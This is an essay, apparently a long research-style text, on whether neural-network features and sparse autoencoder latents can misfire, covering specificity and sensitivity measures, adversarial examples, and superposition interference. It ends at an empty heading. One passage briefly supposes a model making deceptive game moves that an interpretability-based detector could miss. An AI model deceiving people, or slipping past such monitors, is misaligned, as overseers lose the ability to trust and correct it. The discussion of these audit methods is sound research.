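Truth seems the natural standard for judging a feature that controls whether the model answers a factual question. But if we judge each answer separately, an activation counts as correct even when the answer was a lucky guess. We could ask instead whether the model is usually right on questions of the same kind, but then we have to say which questions those are. The model may be reliable about famous researchers, unreliable about their papers, and reliable again about their most cited papers.

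It is also unclear whether the model's internal states can be judged true or false at all. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, discusses findings that relations among a model's activations mirror relations in the world. For example, Abdou and colleagues found that in BERT and two similar models, the similarities between activations for colour words modestly match the similarities between the colours. Williams argues that this match is not enough for the activations to represent colours, because such matches are easy to find. On Williams's view, the model must also use the match in a way that explains its success at a task.

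A rat is a clearer case. Cells in its brain fire when it is at particular places, and the connections between the cells mirror the distances between those places. In several models of route-planning, the rat uses this match to find a short way to its goal. If the match is poor, it takes a longer route, so the layout of the maze explains its success. With a language model that only predicts text, the match with colours may be a by-product of a match with how people use colour words, which could explain the predictions just as well. Williams leaves open that text-only models could represent the world if they perform a task whose success depends on the world. A model that names Karpathy's paper may be performing such a task or continuing a text plausibly, depending on which standard we apply to its answer.

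## Can people or the data supply the standard from outside?

People often choose the standard before the network has learned anything. An image classifier usually ends with one output unit for each class, and its designers decide in advance which unit is for horses and which is for cows. The weights are random at that point, so the horse unit may respond most strongly to bicycles. Its proper domain is already horses, because the designers' decision doesn't depend on what activates the unit. If the trained classifier sees a cow at night and scores "horse" highest, the horse unit has misfired.

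Data can also supply a standard if a researcher knows which variables generated them. But a latent's label usually begins as a description of its activations, so a researcher can't straightforwardly use it to show that some of those activations are wrong.

### Labels that come before the activations

The designers' label and the training history can set different standards. Suppose annotators mislabeled some cows photographed at night as "horse". Training then rewarded the horse unit for responding to those cows, so the responses are correct by the standard of its training history. They are errors by the designers' standard, because the designers meant the unit to detect horses. The designers' standard may also have gaps. If they never considered whether a bronze statue counts as a horse, there may be no fact about whether the unit should respond to one.

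The designers' labels also apply only to the output. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, imagine an explanation of why a classifier labelled an image "building": a hidden neuron that generally activates for hubcaps had an activation of 0.32, and at 0.87 the label would have been "car". The designers chose the classes "building" and "car" but did not assign hubcaps to the neuron. For Browne and Swift, whether a hidden unit means "whiskers" depends on how reliably it correlates with the English concept. This is again a correlational rule, with candidate labels taken from English. Restricting the candidates to English words excludes "horse or cow at night" but leaves "animal" and "silhouette", and we have little reason to expect a network to divide up images as English does. Browne and Swift mention a neuron that activates for cats, foxes and cars.

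With artificial data, a researcher can know what is present in every input. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) wrote a program that makes artificial layer states of 768 numbers each. The program has 16,384 variables, each with its own direction. For every state, it randomly chooses which variables are on, draws a strength for each, and adds up their directions at those strengths. About 34 variables are on at a time. Some tend to occur together, and some can be on only when a more general one is. The researchers then train a sparse autoencoder on the states alone and compare its latents with the program's record of which variables were on. Smaller toy models with known features allow the same comparison.

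The record shows whether a variable was on, but not which variable a latent is supposed to detect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match each latent to the variable whose direction is closest to the one the latent writes. If two variables have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a latent writes along (0.8, 0.6), the dot products are 0.8 and 0.6, so the latent counts as a detector of the first variable. If it also fires when only the second is on, it misfires. This standard is independent of activation because the match uses directions, not firings.

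The standard is still a choice, since the latent might be a good detector of "either variable". *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) builds some test targets by joining variables with "or", since a concept such as "the letter L" might correspond to one variable for the capital and another for the small letter. Any misfires here are also the autoencoder's errors, because a program, not a model, generated the states.

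### Labels written afterwards

Suppose a researcher looks at fifty photographs that activate the horse feature, labels the feature "horse or cow at night", and then checks the label against the same fifty. It will fit them all, because she wrote it to fit them. To learn anything from the check, she has to use photographs that she didn't rely on when writing the label.

In the usual automated version, as Chanin describes it, one language model writes a label for a latent, and a second uses the label to predict whether the latent will fire on held-out text. Chanin ran this test five times on an autoencoder for the language model Gemma-2-2B and got an average score of 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. This consistency doesn't show that the test measures the right thing. Chanin couldn't check it against artificial data, because the variables in that data don't correspond to anything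 a language model could put into words. A model can write labels for natural text, but nobody has a record of which concepts are present in it, so a researcher can at most assume that a correct map from texts to concepts exists.

A test on new inputs can show that a label is wrong, but it can't by itself show that the latent misfired. When a latent fires on something that doesn't fit its label, the researcher can blame the latent or change the label. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) changed the label in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. One of their latents for Claude 3 Sonnet fired on a misspelled variable name in a Python program and on similar bugs in two other programming languages, but not on a misspelling in ordinary English. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, so they concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code. They could instead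 have called it a detector of misspelled names that had misfired on the division by zero.

Widening the label was sensible, since the researchers wanted an accurate description. Evidence beyond the activations also supported the wider label, because Claude produced an error message for correct code when they amplified the latent. But if researchers widen a label to fit every unexpected activation, it can't serve as a standard of error. It can do so only if someone keeps it fixed, and they then need a reason for choosing that label, such as how the network uses the latent or what they want to use it for.

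### Specificity and sensitivity

With a fixed label, we can count misfires and misses. Turner, Jermyn and Batson, in *Measuring feature sensitivity using dataset filtering*, define two measures. Specificity is the probability that the concept is present, given that the feature fires. Sensitivity is the probability that the feature fires, given that the concept is present. (In medicine, "specificity" means something else, the proportion of healthy people whom a test clears.)

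Using the response rates from the earlier example, the horse feature behaves as follows in 10,000 ordinary scenes.

| Scene | Feature fires | Feature is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 900 | 100 |
| Cow at night | 60 | 40 |
| Anything else | 0 | 8,900 |

For the label "horse",

specificity = 900 / (900 + 60) = 93.8%

sensitivity = 900 / (900 + 100) = 90%.

If the label is "horse", about 6% of the feature's activations are misfires, and it misses 10% of horses. For "horse or cow at night", specificity is 960 / 960, or 100%, and sensitivity is 960 / 1,100, or 87.3%. As under the correlational rule, "whatever activates this feature" scores best, with 100% on both. We therefore have to choose the label on other grounds before we can use the scores to count errors.

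If the label is fixed as "horse", firing on a cow is an error no matter how often it happens. At the night camera, where "night cow" fit better than "horse" under the correlational rule, 10,000 scenes include 100 horses and 1,000 night cows. The feature fires on 90 of the horses and 600 of the cows. Its sensitivity to horses is still 90%, but its specificity, the share of its firings that are on horses, falls to 90 / 690, or 13%. It is then a horse detector that is usually wrong when it fires. A specificity score therefore means little unless we know which population of inputs it was measured on.

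Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure the same two quantities, which they call precision and recall, and combine them into an F1 score, their harmonic mean. A perfect detector scores 1, and the horse feature scores 0.92 in ordinary scenes. The latents of their best type of autoencoder averaged about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct answers reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent variables, so the states contained enough information for a better result. Letting more latents be active at once raised recall but lowered precision.

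### Measurements on language models

Templeton and colleagues measured specificity for four latents with simple labels, such as references to the Golden Gate Bridge. They drew about 1,000 activations of each latent from the autoencoder's training data, and Claude 3 Opus rated how well the label fitted the text, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. Ratings were high for strong activations and fell as activation weakened. The bridge latent, for example, seems to fire weakly for other San Francisco landmarks.

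The weak activation has several possible explanations, and whether the latent made a mistake depends on which is right. The activation might come from interference, where features with overlapping directions activate one another, in which case it would be a misfire. The label might instead be too narrow, in which case the response to another landmark would be correct. Weak activation might also reflect low confidence that the bridge is relevant, which would be reasonable and not clearly an error. The ratings alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases. The four latents were also not a representative sample, though randomly chosen latents were still more specific than randomly chosen neurons.

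Sensitivity was harder to measure because it requires a fair sample of texts that fit the label. As a basic check, Templeton and colleagues ran Claude on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages, and the bridge latent was the most active every time. In July 2024, Turner and colleagues ran a larger test in which, for each of the four labels, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the relevance of 160,000 short passages from 0 to 10. Too few passages concerned the bridge to test its latent, but the other three latents were inactive in most of the passages where their concept was present, even when it was highly relevant.

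The latent labelled "brain sciences", for instance, did not activate on a passage about what stops nerve fibres from growing through scar tissue. This apparent miss may only show that the label was too broad, since the strongest examples that Templeton and colleagues printed for the latent are mostly remarks about books and courses on neuroscience. Turner and colleagues also found signs that several latents split a broad topic between them, in which case no single latent should respond to all of it.

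Tian, Tian and Hu (*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, 2025) avoided this ambiguity by not using labels. For each latent, they collected 15 text snippets that activated it and had a language model write ten new texts like them. The latent's sensitivity was the proportion of new texts that activated it. In autoencoders for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, sensitivity averaged 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. They left out latents that activated too rarely to provide 15 snippets, or that often stopped activating when the snippets were shortened. This excluded 51% of latents in the smaller autoencoders and 79% in the largest, so the averages mostly describe common and simple latents.

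Some latents with clear meanings often failed to fire on new texts. In a dictionary of a million latents, 1,347 latents scored at least 0.9 on automated interpretability, but 82 of them fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The texts themselves don't seem to explain these failures. Annotators who didn't know where each text came from judged 62 texts that had failed to activate their latents. They rated 79% of these "indistinguishable" from the activating snippets, compared with 83% of texts that had activated the latents.

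This method can detect misses but not misfires, because whatever activates a latent helps to define what the new texts should resemble. Suppose we apply it to the horse feature and the new scenes match the proportions of its activations, with 94% horses and 6% night cows. The feature's sensitivity is then

0.94 × 0.9 + 0.06 × 0.6 = 0.88.

The feature's failure to fire on two in five night cows would count against it, although someone who keeps the label "horse" would say it was right not to fire. A miss may also reflect how the autoencoder divides up the model's activations. Tian and colleagues cite earlier work on absorption, in which a latent for mathematics fails to fire on a text about algebra because a more specific algebra latent fires instead.

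Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found another source of misses in the autoencoder. They studied autoencoders for GPT-2 that keep only the *k* highest-scoring latents on each input, and measured sensitivity, or how often a latent that fires on a text also fires on a paraphrase. For latents active on 0.5% to 5% of tokens, sensitivity fell from 0.650 to 0.585 as the dictionary grew from 3,072 to 12,288 latents and *k* grew with it. When they varied *k* and dictionary size separately, raising *k* from 32 to 128 lowered average sensitivity from 0.645 to 0.497, while dictionary size made little difference. Latents that had scored barely high enough to be kept were the most likely to drop out, because a small change in wording could raise another latent's score above theirs.

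Tian and colleagues had found that average sensitivity rises when more latents are active at once. Both findings may be correct, because the two studies used different models and different kinds of new text, and Huang and colleagues' result concerns rarer latents. A paraphrase test also assumes that a latent should respond to meaning. A latent for the word "primary" would correctly stay inactive if the paraphrase used "elementary", so Huang and colleagues call sensitivity "a reliability probe, not a semantic oracle".

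### A thermometer in the sun

A thermometer on a sunny wall reads 35 °C when the air is at 25 °C. Its liquid has expanded as it should at 35 °C, so the reading correctly gives the thermometer's own temperature. It is wrong only for someone who wants to know the air temperature. One could object that a feature's errors are of the same kind if the standard comes from outside. The network computes whatever its weights and input determine, and the mismatch is between that result and our label, so the error is ours, not the network's.

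An online post, *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, gives an example that strengthens the objection for latents. Suppose a language model was never trained on Wikipedia, but researchers train an autoencoder on the model's activations for text that includes Wikipedia. The autoencoder may well produce a latent for Wikipedia's citation syntax, because it would help compress those activations. According to the post, this latent would not be a feature of the model. Even if we measured its specificity and sensitivity precisely, its misfires wouldn't be mistakes by the model.

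The objection is less convincing for a classifier's horse unit, because training fitted the network's weights to the designers' labels. The standard therefore helped to shape the network, whereas a thermometer's reader does nothing to shape the thermometer. The objection does seem right for a label that someone writes for a latent after training, since that label played no part in forming the model. Even then, the error is real given what the reader wants to know, just as the thermometer is in fact wrong by ten degrees if its reader wants the temperature of the air.

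Someone auditing a model can accept the objection and continue the audit. A person who needs the air temperature will move the thermometer into the shade without first deciding whether it misrepresented anything. Similarly, an auditor who uses a "harmful request" latent to flag messages needs to know how many of the flagged messages are harmful and how many harmful messages it misses. She can use her own definition of harm, because the flags are meant to find what she is looking for. That standard is enough to set a threshold, compare the latent with another detector, or decide whether to rely on it for the kind of messages she has tested. An auditor needs no more than the view, described in the same post, that latents are just useful tools for describing and manipulating activations.

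She does need more if she wants to predict how the latent will behave elsewhere. In the post's second example, a language model plays the board game Risk and the computer game Civilization, and its deceptive moves come from a general feature for power dynamics. The model has no feature for deception, but researchers find a latent that seems to detect strategic deception in those games. An audit of the games might find almost no errors. But the latent could miss other kinds of deception that came from the same power-dynamics feature, and the auditor's standard would let her recognise those misses only after she had found them some other way. She also couldn't tell from her counts whether the model had mistaken a harmless request for a harmful one or the latent was a poor measure of what the model had computed. An engineer would need to know which, because retraining the autoencoder would fix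 only the second problem.

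## Do adversarial images make features fire wrongly, or show what they respond to?

Researchers can deliberately make images that a network will misclassify. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for such images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly, chose a different class for each, and searched for the smallest change in the pixel values that would make the network choose that class. They succeeded with every image they tried, and people could hardly see the changes. In one set of examples, AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, labelled every altered picture an ostrich.

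The direction of an adversarial change matters more than its size. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an average change of about 0.06 made one network misclassify every handwritten digit, while random noise of 0.1 caused no errors. Images altered to fool one network often fooled others too, even some trained on entirely different images, so separate networks must partly share whatever the alterations exploit.

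### A bird detector that fires without birds

Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, examined how adversarial images affect neurons inside a network. They made ten adversarial versions of each of 50,000 photographs, targeting the ten classes to which the networks had assigned the lowest probabilities. For each neuron, they looked at the 1% of ordinary photographs and the 1% of adversarial images that activated it most.

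Neuron 147, in a late layer of the image classifier VGG-16, seemed to detect birds' heads in ordinary photographs. The adversarial images that activated it most showed many kinds of objects, but the network misclassified most of them as birds. The neuron also did not activate on adversarial images of real birds. If its label is "bird head", it fired wrongly on the first group and wrongly failed to fire on the second. Other neurons behaved similarly. The more specific a neuron seemed on ordinary photographs, the less its activations on adversarial images depended on what the images showed, and the more they depended on the class the attack targeted.

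In a shorter paper with the same title, Dong, Bao and colleagues (2019) counted the neurons that matched a recognisable concept. In VGG-16, 34.6% of neurons matched an object on ordinary images, but only 6.4% did on adversarial ones. The researchers then tried adversarial training, in which a network trains on altered images with their correct labels, and added a penalty for internal activations that differed from those for the original image. The share of neurons matching an object on adversarial images rose to 17.4% in VGG-16, but only from 6.1% to 6.8% in ResNet-18, another classifier.

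Dong and colleagues concluded from the 2017 results that these neurons never truly detected objects and respond only to patches that help to tell classes apart. That conclusion seems premature, because they had designed the attack to make the network answer "bird", and a late-layer neuron that favours this answer will probably become more active however the attack works. We still need to know what in the altered image activated it.

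The attack may add a faint pattern that tends to appear with birds in ordinary photographs and that the neuron was responding to all along. We can call such a pattern a brittle cue. Alternatively, there may be interference, where the attack adds traces of many things unrelated to birds and their small effects on the neuron add up.

### Useful patterns that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made the case for brittle cues. They define a feature as any function from images to numbers, which covers both a measurable property of an image and a neuron's activation. They scale each feature so that its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. Let *y* be +1 if the correct label is "horse" and −1 if it is "cow". A feature *f* is useful if

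E_D [ y × f(x) ] > 0,

where the average is over the data distribution *D*. It is robustly useful if the average stays above 0 when an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to every image (this δ is a change in pixels, not the rate of change of the loss in the training account):

E_D [ min over δ of y × f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust.

Suppose half the images show horses and half show cows. One feature measures the animal's outline. It scores +1 on 90% of horses and −1 on the other 10%, with the reverse for cows, so its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If an attacker can shift the score by 0.1, its usefulness under attack is 0.7. Another feature measures a faint texture that agrees with the label on 95% of images, which gives it a usefulness of 0.9. But the attacker can shift this score by 2, which lowers its usefulness to −1.1. Training a classifier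 only for accuracy encourages it to rely on the texture, which would make it easy to fool.

Ilyas and colleagues emphasise that a classifier has no reason to treat ears or a tail as more natural evidence than any other pattern that predicts the label equally well. On their view, an alteration seems negligible because we judge similarity by a human standard. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of the work, asks whether such patterns are real aspects of the world, and suggests that we may miss them because our eyesight isn't sharp enough or because we can't take in patterns spread across a whole image. A creature with better eyesight might describe an altered photograph as a cow with a horse's texture.

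### Training on labels that look wrong

To test for brittle cues, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong. For each image, they chose a new class, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary classifier choose that class, and labeled the image with it. A photograph that still obviously shows a dog might now be labeled "cat". They then trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on ordinary images with ordinary labels.

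The new classifier did much better on ordinary images than it would have if the perturbations only exploited flaws peculiar to the first classifier. In that case, it would have learned nothing from them that helps with such images. The table gives its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and on Restricted ImageNet, which is drawn from a larger collection.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
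|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule is the harder test. If every dog is labelled "cat", a classifier that learns from the visible animals will call ordinary dogs cats. An accuracy of 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing, therefore means that the classifier learned a good deal from the perturbations, and that what it learned also holds for ordinary images. The types of network that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by attacks made for the original classifier, as we should expect if attacks transfer because networks rely on the same brittle cues.

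Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the cues by making new training images that matched the originals only in the activations they produced in the next-to-last layer of an adversarially trained network. Patterns that didn't affect those activations no longer predicted the label. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier that was accurate and fairly hard to attack, so vulnerability depends partly on the data, not only on the training method.

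In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several replies published in the online journal Distill, Goh (2019) pointed out that the perturbations might also contain faint traces of robust features, such as a slight outline of the new class. He found that in a version of the experiment with random labels, robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. This weakens the result for random labels. Leakage is a less likely explanation for the result with the fixed rule, where the robust features in the images mostly point to the wrong class.

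Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that exploit flaws in a particular classifier rather than patterns in the data. These examples don't transfer to other networks, and a new classifier can't learn anything useful from them. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and say their results don't exclude other sources of adversarial examples. So some attacks work by adding patterns associated with the new class in ordinary images, and others don't. When an adversarial image activates a neuron, knowing that the image fooled the network isn't enough to tell which kind of attack it was.

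The definitions don't settle the question either. Ilyas and colleagues credit Goh (2019) with observing in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* that a useful, non-robust feature can combine a useful robust feature with a useless brittle one. For example, the outline score, which has a usefulness of 0.8, can be added to a score of +1 or −1 that is unrelated to the label but that an attacker can shift by 2. After rescaling, the combined feature has a usefulness of 0.8 / √2 = 0.57, which falls to (0.7 − 2) / √2 = −0.92 under attack. By the definitions it is useful and non-robust, although the brittle part carries no information about horses. Ilyas and colleagues reply that a classifier couldn't have learned from such features in their experiment. But a neuron that responds to its own property and also picks up unrelated signals, as the interference explanation proposes, would be a feature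 of this kind.

### How interference adds up

Two directions don't interfere if they are at right angles, because moving along one leaves the score on the other unchanged. A layer with *n* neurons has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another. If the layer represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, and activating one will slightly change the scores of others. A neuron that responds to several things is not enough to show superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the directions could all be at right angles to one another but not line up with single neurons. By their definition, features are in superposition only if their directions overlap and each feature's value can still be recovered accurately enough.

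Recovery is possible because most features are absent from most inputs. Suppose a layer represents a target feature and fifty others, each of whose directions has a dot product of 0.1 with the target's. If the target's own property is present at strength *s*, and the others at strengths *s*₁ to *s*₅₀, the target's activation is

a = max(0, s + 0.1 × (s₁ + s₂ + ... + s₅₀) − 0.35).

The negative offset, or bias, of −0.35 keeps small amounts of interference from activating the target.

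| What the input contains | Target's own property | Interference | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target's property at strength 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Three of the others at strength 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All fifty of the others at strength 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

An ordinary input might contain three other features at full strength, and the target feature correctly does not fire. The attacker instead adds a small amount of all fifty other features, and the target fires even though its own property is absent.

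The attack is also smaller than the ordinary input by the measure that usually matters to an attacker, the square root of the sum of the squared strengths. Three features at strength 1 have a size of 1.73, and fifty at 0.1 have a size of 0.71. If an attacker spreads a size of 0.71 evenly over *n* features, each has a strength of 0.71 / √n, so the interference is 0.1 × 0.71 × √n. This is only 0.07 with one feature but passes 0.35 with 25. An adversarial perturbation may look like noise to us because it consists of faint traces of many features that have nothing in common except their overlap with the target.

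Interference can also stop a feature from firing, which seems to have happened to neuron 147 on real birds. Suppose the target's property is present at strength 1 and fifty other features each have an overlap of −0.1 with the target. If the attacker adds each of the fifty at strength 0.13, together they subtract 0.65 from the target's input, and the bias cancels the remaining 0.35.

### A misfire by stipulation

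This example gives us a clear misfire, but only because we stipulated the features. The target fires on any input in which its own strength, plus a tenth of the total strength of the others, is more than 0.35. If we took that condition as its content, the activation of 0.15 would be correct. We call it a misfire because we set up the example with fifty-one separate properties and said which of them the target was for. Like a program that records which variables were on, this gives us a standard that doesn't depend on the activations. Nobody has such a list for a trained image classifier.

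Even without a list of hidden features, training may still provide some evidence about them. Suppose each of the fifty other features is present at strength 1 in 2% of ordinary inputs, independently of the rest. Four or more of them will then occur together in about 1.8% of inputs. With exactly four, the target fires at 0.05 when its own property is absent. If the network would do better with an activation of 0, training pushes against this response every time it occurs, and the attack produces more of a response that training already penalised. But to apply this argument to a neuron in a real classifier, we would have to show that the network does better when interference doesn't activate the neuron. If the neuron's responses to fifty other things help the network, they aren't harmful interference.

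### Toy models and ResNet18

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the interference explanation on small networks with known features. Each network receives 100 numbers, one for each feature, compresses them into 20, and is trained to reconstruct the original 100. If most features are usually present, storing them all would cause a lot of interference, so the network stores only some. As features become rarer, it stores more of them in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Gorton and Lewis therefore controlled superposition by changing how often features occurred. They trained 30 networks this way, then attacked each by changing its inputs by up to 10% of the average input size.

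Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where the network stored features in opposite pairs. In a version with a different attack, the correlation between vulnerability and the number of features per dimension was about 0.99. Gorton and Lewis then made the networks more robust with adversarial training and found that this reduced superposition. In one comparison, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Attacks on the ordinary network also activated many overlapping features at once, as in the worked example.

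Gorton and Lewis then looked for the same effects in ResNet18, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They couldn't change the amount of superposition in a real model or measure it directly, so they relied on sparse autoencoders. With the same number of active latents, the autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately in adversarially trained versions of ResNet18. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can't think of another explanation. Shi and colleagues object that nobody has tested the alternatives. For example, robust networks might have simpler activations for some other reason.

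Gorton and Lewis also counted how many latents were active on 100,000 ordinary images and on adversarial versions of them. They used an attack that changes the image in one step (FGSM) and a stronger one that takes many small steps (PGD).

| Stage of ResNet18 | Ordinary images | One-step attack | Many-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Second | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Third | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
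| Last | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

The rise from 126 to 351 active latents in the last stage is what we should expect if the stronger attack activates a great many features slightly, but there are other possible explanations. The attack might add several brittle cues and so activate the latents for those cues. An autoencoder trained on ordinary activations may also need more latents to reconstruct any unusual state. The one-step attack hardly changed the count in the last stage, though such attacks can be very effective. In tests by Dong, Bao and colleagues, one cut ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from 66.3% to 4.4%. If Gorton and Lewis's one-step attack was roughly as successful, an attack can work without a large rise in active latents.

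Gorton and Lewis acknowledge most of these limits. They say their results can't show how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in real models or rule out other causes, though they think superposition is a major factor and may be the main one.

### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

If attacks exploit interference, we should be able to predict them from the overlaps between directions. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) does this for a network that adds up evidence. Each part of the input counts as evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. The network must pass this information through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes.

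Let **w**_cow and **w**_horse be the directions along which the network reads evidence for the two classes. To turn "cow" into "horse" with the smallest change, an attacker should change the evidence for each class *c* in proportion to

**w**_c · (**w**_horse − **w**_cow).

Stevinson and colleagues illustrate this with three classes in two dimensions, which we can call cow, horse and truck. Let the cow direction be (1, 0), the horse direction (0, 1) and the truck direction (0.71, −0.71). The best attack for turning a cow into a horse follows the horse direction minus the cow direction, which is (−1, 1). This changes the evidence for cows by −1, for horses by +1 and for trucks by −1.41. The evidence for trucks changes most, although trucks have nothing to do with the choice between a horse and a cow. If the truck direction were (0.71, 0.71), the same attack would leave the evidence for trucks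 unchanged.

Attacks found by a standard search method closely matched these predictions, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match). They transferred between networks with similar overlaps. Only 5% of attacks worked on a second network when the training data left the overlaps free to vary, but 98% did when correlations in the data forced both networks into nearly the same arrangement. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the directions settled at right angles to each other and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

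In this task, an attack succeeds only if the network's answer changes and the correct answer doesn't. The researchers could check the correct answer by adding up the evidence again after the attack, so the errors are as clear as in the worked example, and for the same reason. The task contains no brittle cues (patterns that merely tend to accompany a class), because every piece of evidence counts towards the correct answer. The experiment therefore shows that interference is enough to make a network vulnerable, but it couldn't have shown whether brittle cues are enough too.

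Stevinson and colleagues also tested image classifiers, adding a narrow layer before the output. An attack that turned a truck into a car, for example, also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". They compared these effects on other classes with what the overlaps predicted. For CIFAR-10's ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Many ordinary classifiers already have fewer dimensions than classes at this point. ResNet-18, for example, uses 512 numbers to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes.

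This is good evidence that attacks on these classifiers follow the overlaps when the overlaps are large. However, as Shi and colleagues note, the networks remained about equally easy to attack at every width. If interference in the last layer were the main cause, they should have become harder to attack as that layer grew wider. Interference in earlier layers or brittle cues might explain why they didn't. Stevinson and colleagues conclude only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

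### More robust with more features

If superposition causes vulnerability, we might expect adversarial training always to reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it doesn't. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer, work out each latent's share *p*ᵢ of the total activation, and define the effective number of features as

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

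If four latents have equal shares, *F* is 4. If one has a 97% share and the other three have 1% each, *F* is about 1.2. The paper's measure of superposition is *F* divided by the number of neurons. For a layer of two neurons, that is 2 in the first case and about 0.6 in the second.

Adversarial training sometimes raised this measure and sometimes lowered it, across several types of network and three sets of images. As they became more robust, networks with plenty of capacity for an easy task used more features, while those with a hard task or little capacity used fewer. Bereska and colleagues conclude that their results contradict the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability.

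The results contradict the simple claim that more superposition always means more vulnerability, but they are weaker evidence against the idea that some attacks work through interference. *F* measures how evenly activation is spread over latents, not how much their directions overlap. A robust network might use more features but arrange them so that an attacker can't easily combine their effects. Gorton and Lewis had noticed something similar in their toy models, where robust networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict. They suggested that some arrangements are more vulnerable than others with the same number of features. Both studies' evidence about real networks also depends on autoencoders, whose dictionaries may not match the features the networks use.

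In a September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link overlapping directions to vulnerability, but that nobody yet knows how common this mechanism is in deep networks.

### One attack can do both

An attack can use both brittle cues and interference. In the example with three classes, the attack on a cow adds some real evidence for "horse", removes some for "cow" and removes more for "truck". The squared changes are 1, 1 and 2, so the change to the truck evidence, which works purely by interference, makes up half of the total. A new network trained on such images with the label "horse" could still learn something true about horses from the added horse evidence.

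Ilyas and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with a good deal of interference. Gorton and Lewis go further and suggest that interference can explain the result by itself, because attacks combine many features that are useful in their own right. This seems doubtful as it stands, because a feature may be useful for recognising ships without being useful for recognising horses. A new classifier could learn about horses from a trace of a ship only if the trace also occurred more often in ordinary photographs of horses than in other photographs. The trace would then be a brittle cue for horses, whatever else it indicates.

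### Whether the neuron made a mistake

Suppose an adversarial attack alters a photograph of a cow so that it activates a horse neuron, and the network answers "horse". The answer is wrong, but whether the neuron has misfired may depend on how the attack worked and on what determines the neuron's content.

| What determines the content | Attack adds a brittle cue | Attack works by interference |
|---|---|---|
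| Whatever activates the neuron | Correct | Correct |
| The property that training favoured it for detecting | Probably correct | Misfire |
| What must be present for later layers to succeed | Misfire | Misfire |

The middle row follows Neander's approach to the frog's signal. If training favoured the neuron's response to a faint texture, then the neuron represents that texture, and the attacker has added it to the image of the cow. In a case of interference, the altered image contains traces of other properties but not the property the neuron represents, and training presumably never favoured a response to that combination. On this approach, we could find out whether the neuron had fired wrongly by identifying the mechanism of the attack in an experiment.

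The last row follows Millikan's approach. If later layers succeed only when a horse is present, the neuron's response to the texture is like a bird's response to a hover fly. The bird's wasp detector has misfired, even though the stripes are real and most things with such stripes may well be wasps. Evidence that a pattern is useful in ordinary photographs therefore doesn't show that the neuron responded correctly to it on a cow.

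Training history may support calling a neuron's response an error even when the neuron relies on a brittle cue. In the faint-texture example, 5% of ordinary cows have the texture of a horse. If the neuron makes the network classify those cows as horses, training pushes against its response to them, even if the texture is so useful overall that the network keeps relying on it. The attacked image of a cow resembles these ordinary failures, so we have the same reason to call the neuron's response to it an error. We would not have this reason if the texture had never caused misclassifications in training.

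For neuron 147, we don't know which column applies. A brittle cue for birds could explain both sets of results if the attack added it to images of other objects and removed it from images of birds. "Bird head" would then be the wrong label, and under a better label the neuron might have made no mistakes. Interference could also explain both sets of results, in which case "bird head" might be the right label. Dong and colleagues inferred from the adversarial images that the neuron had never detected bird heads, but this inference would be sound only if they had excluded interference.

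### An experiment to separate them

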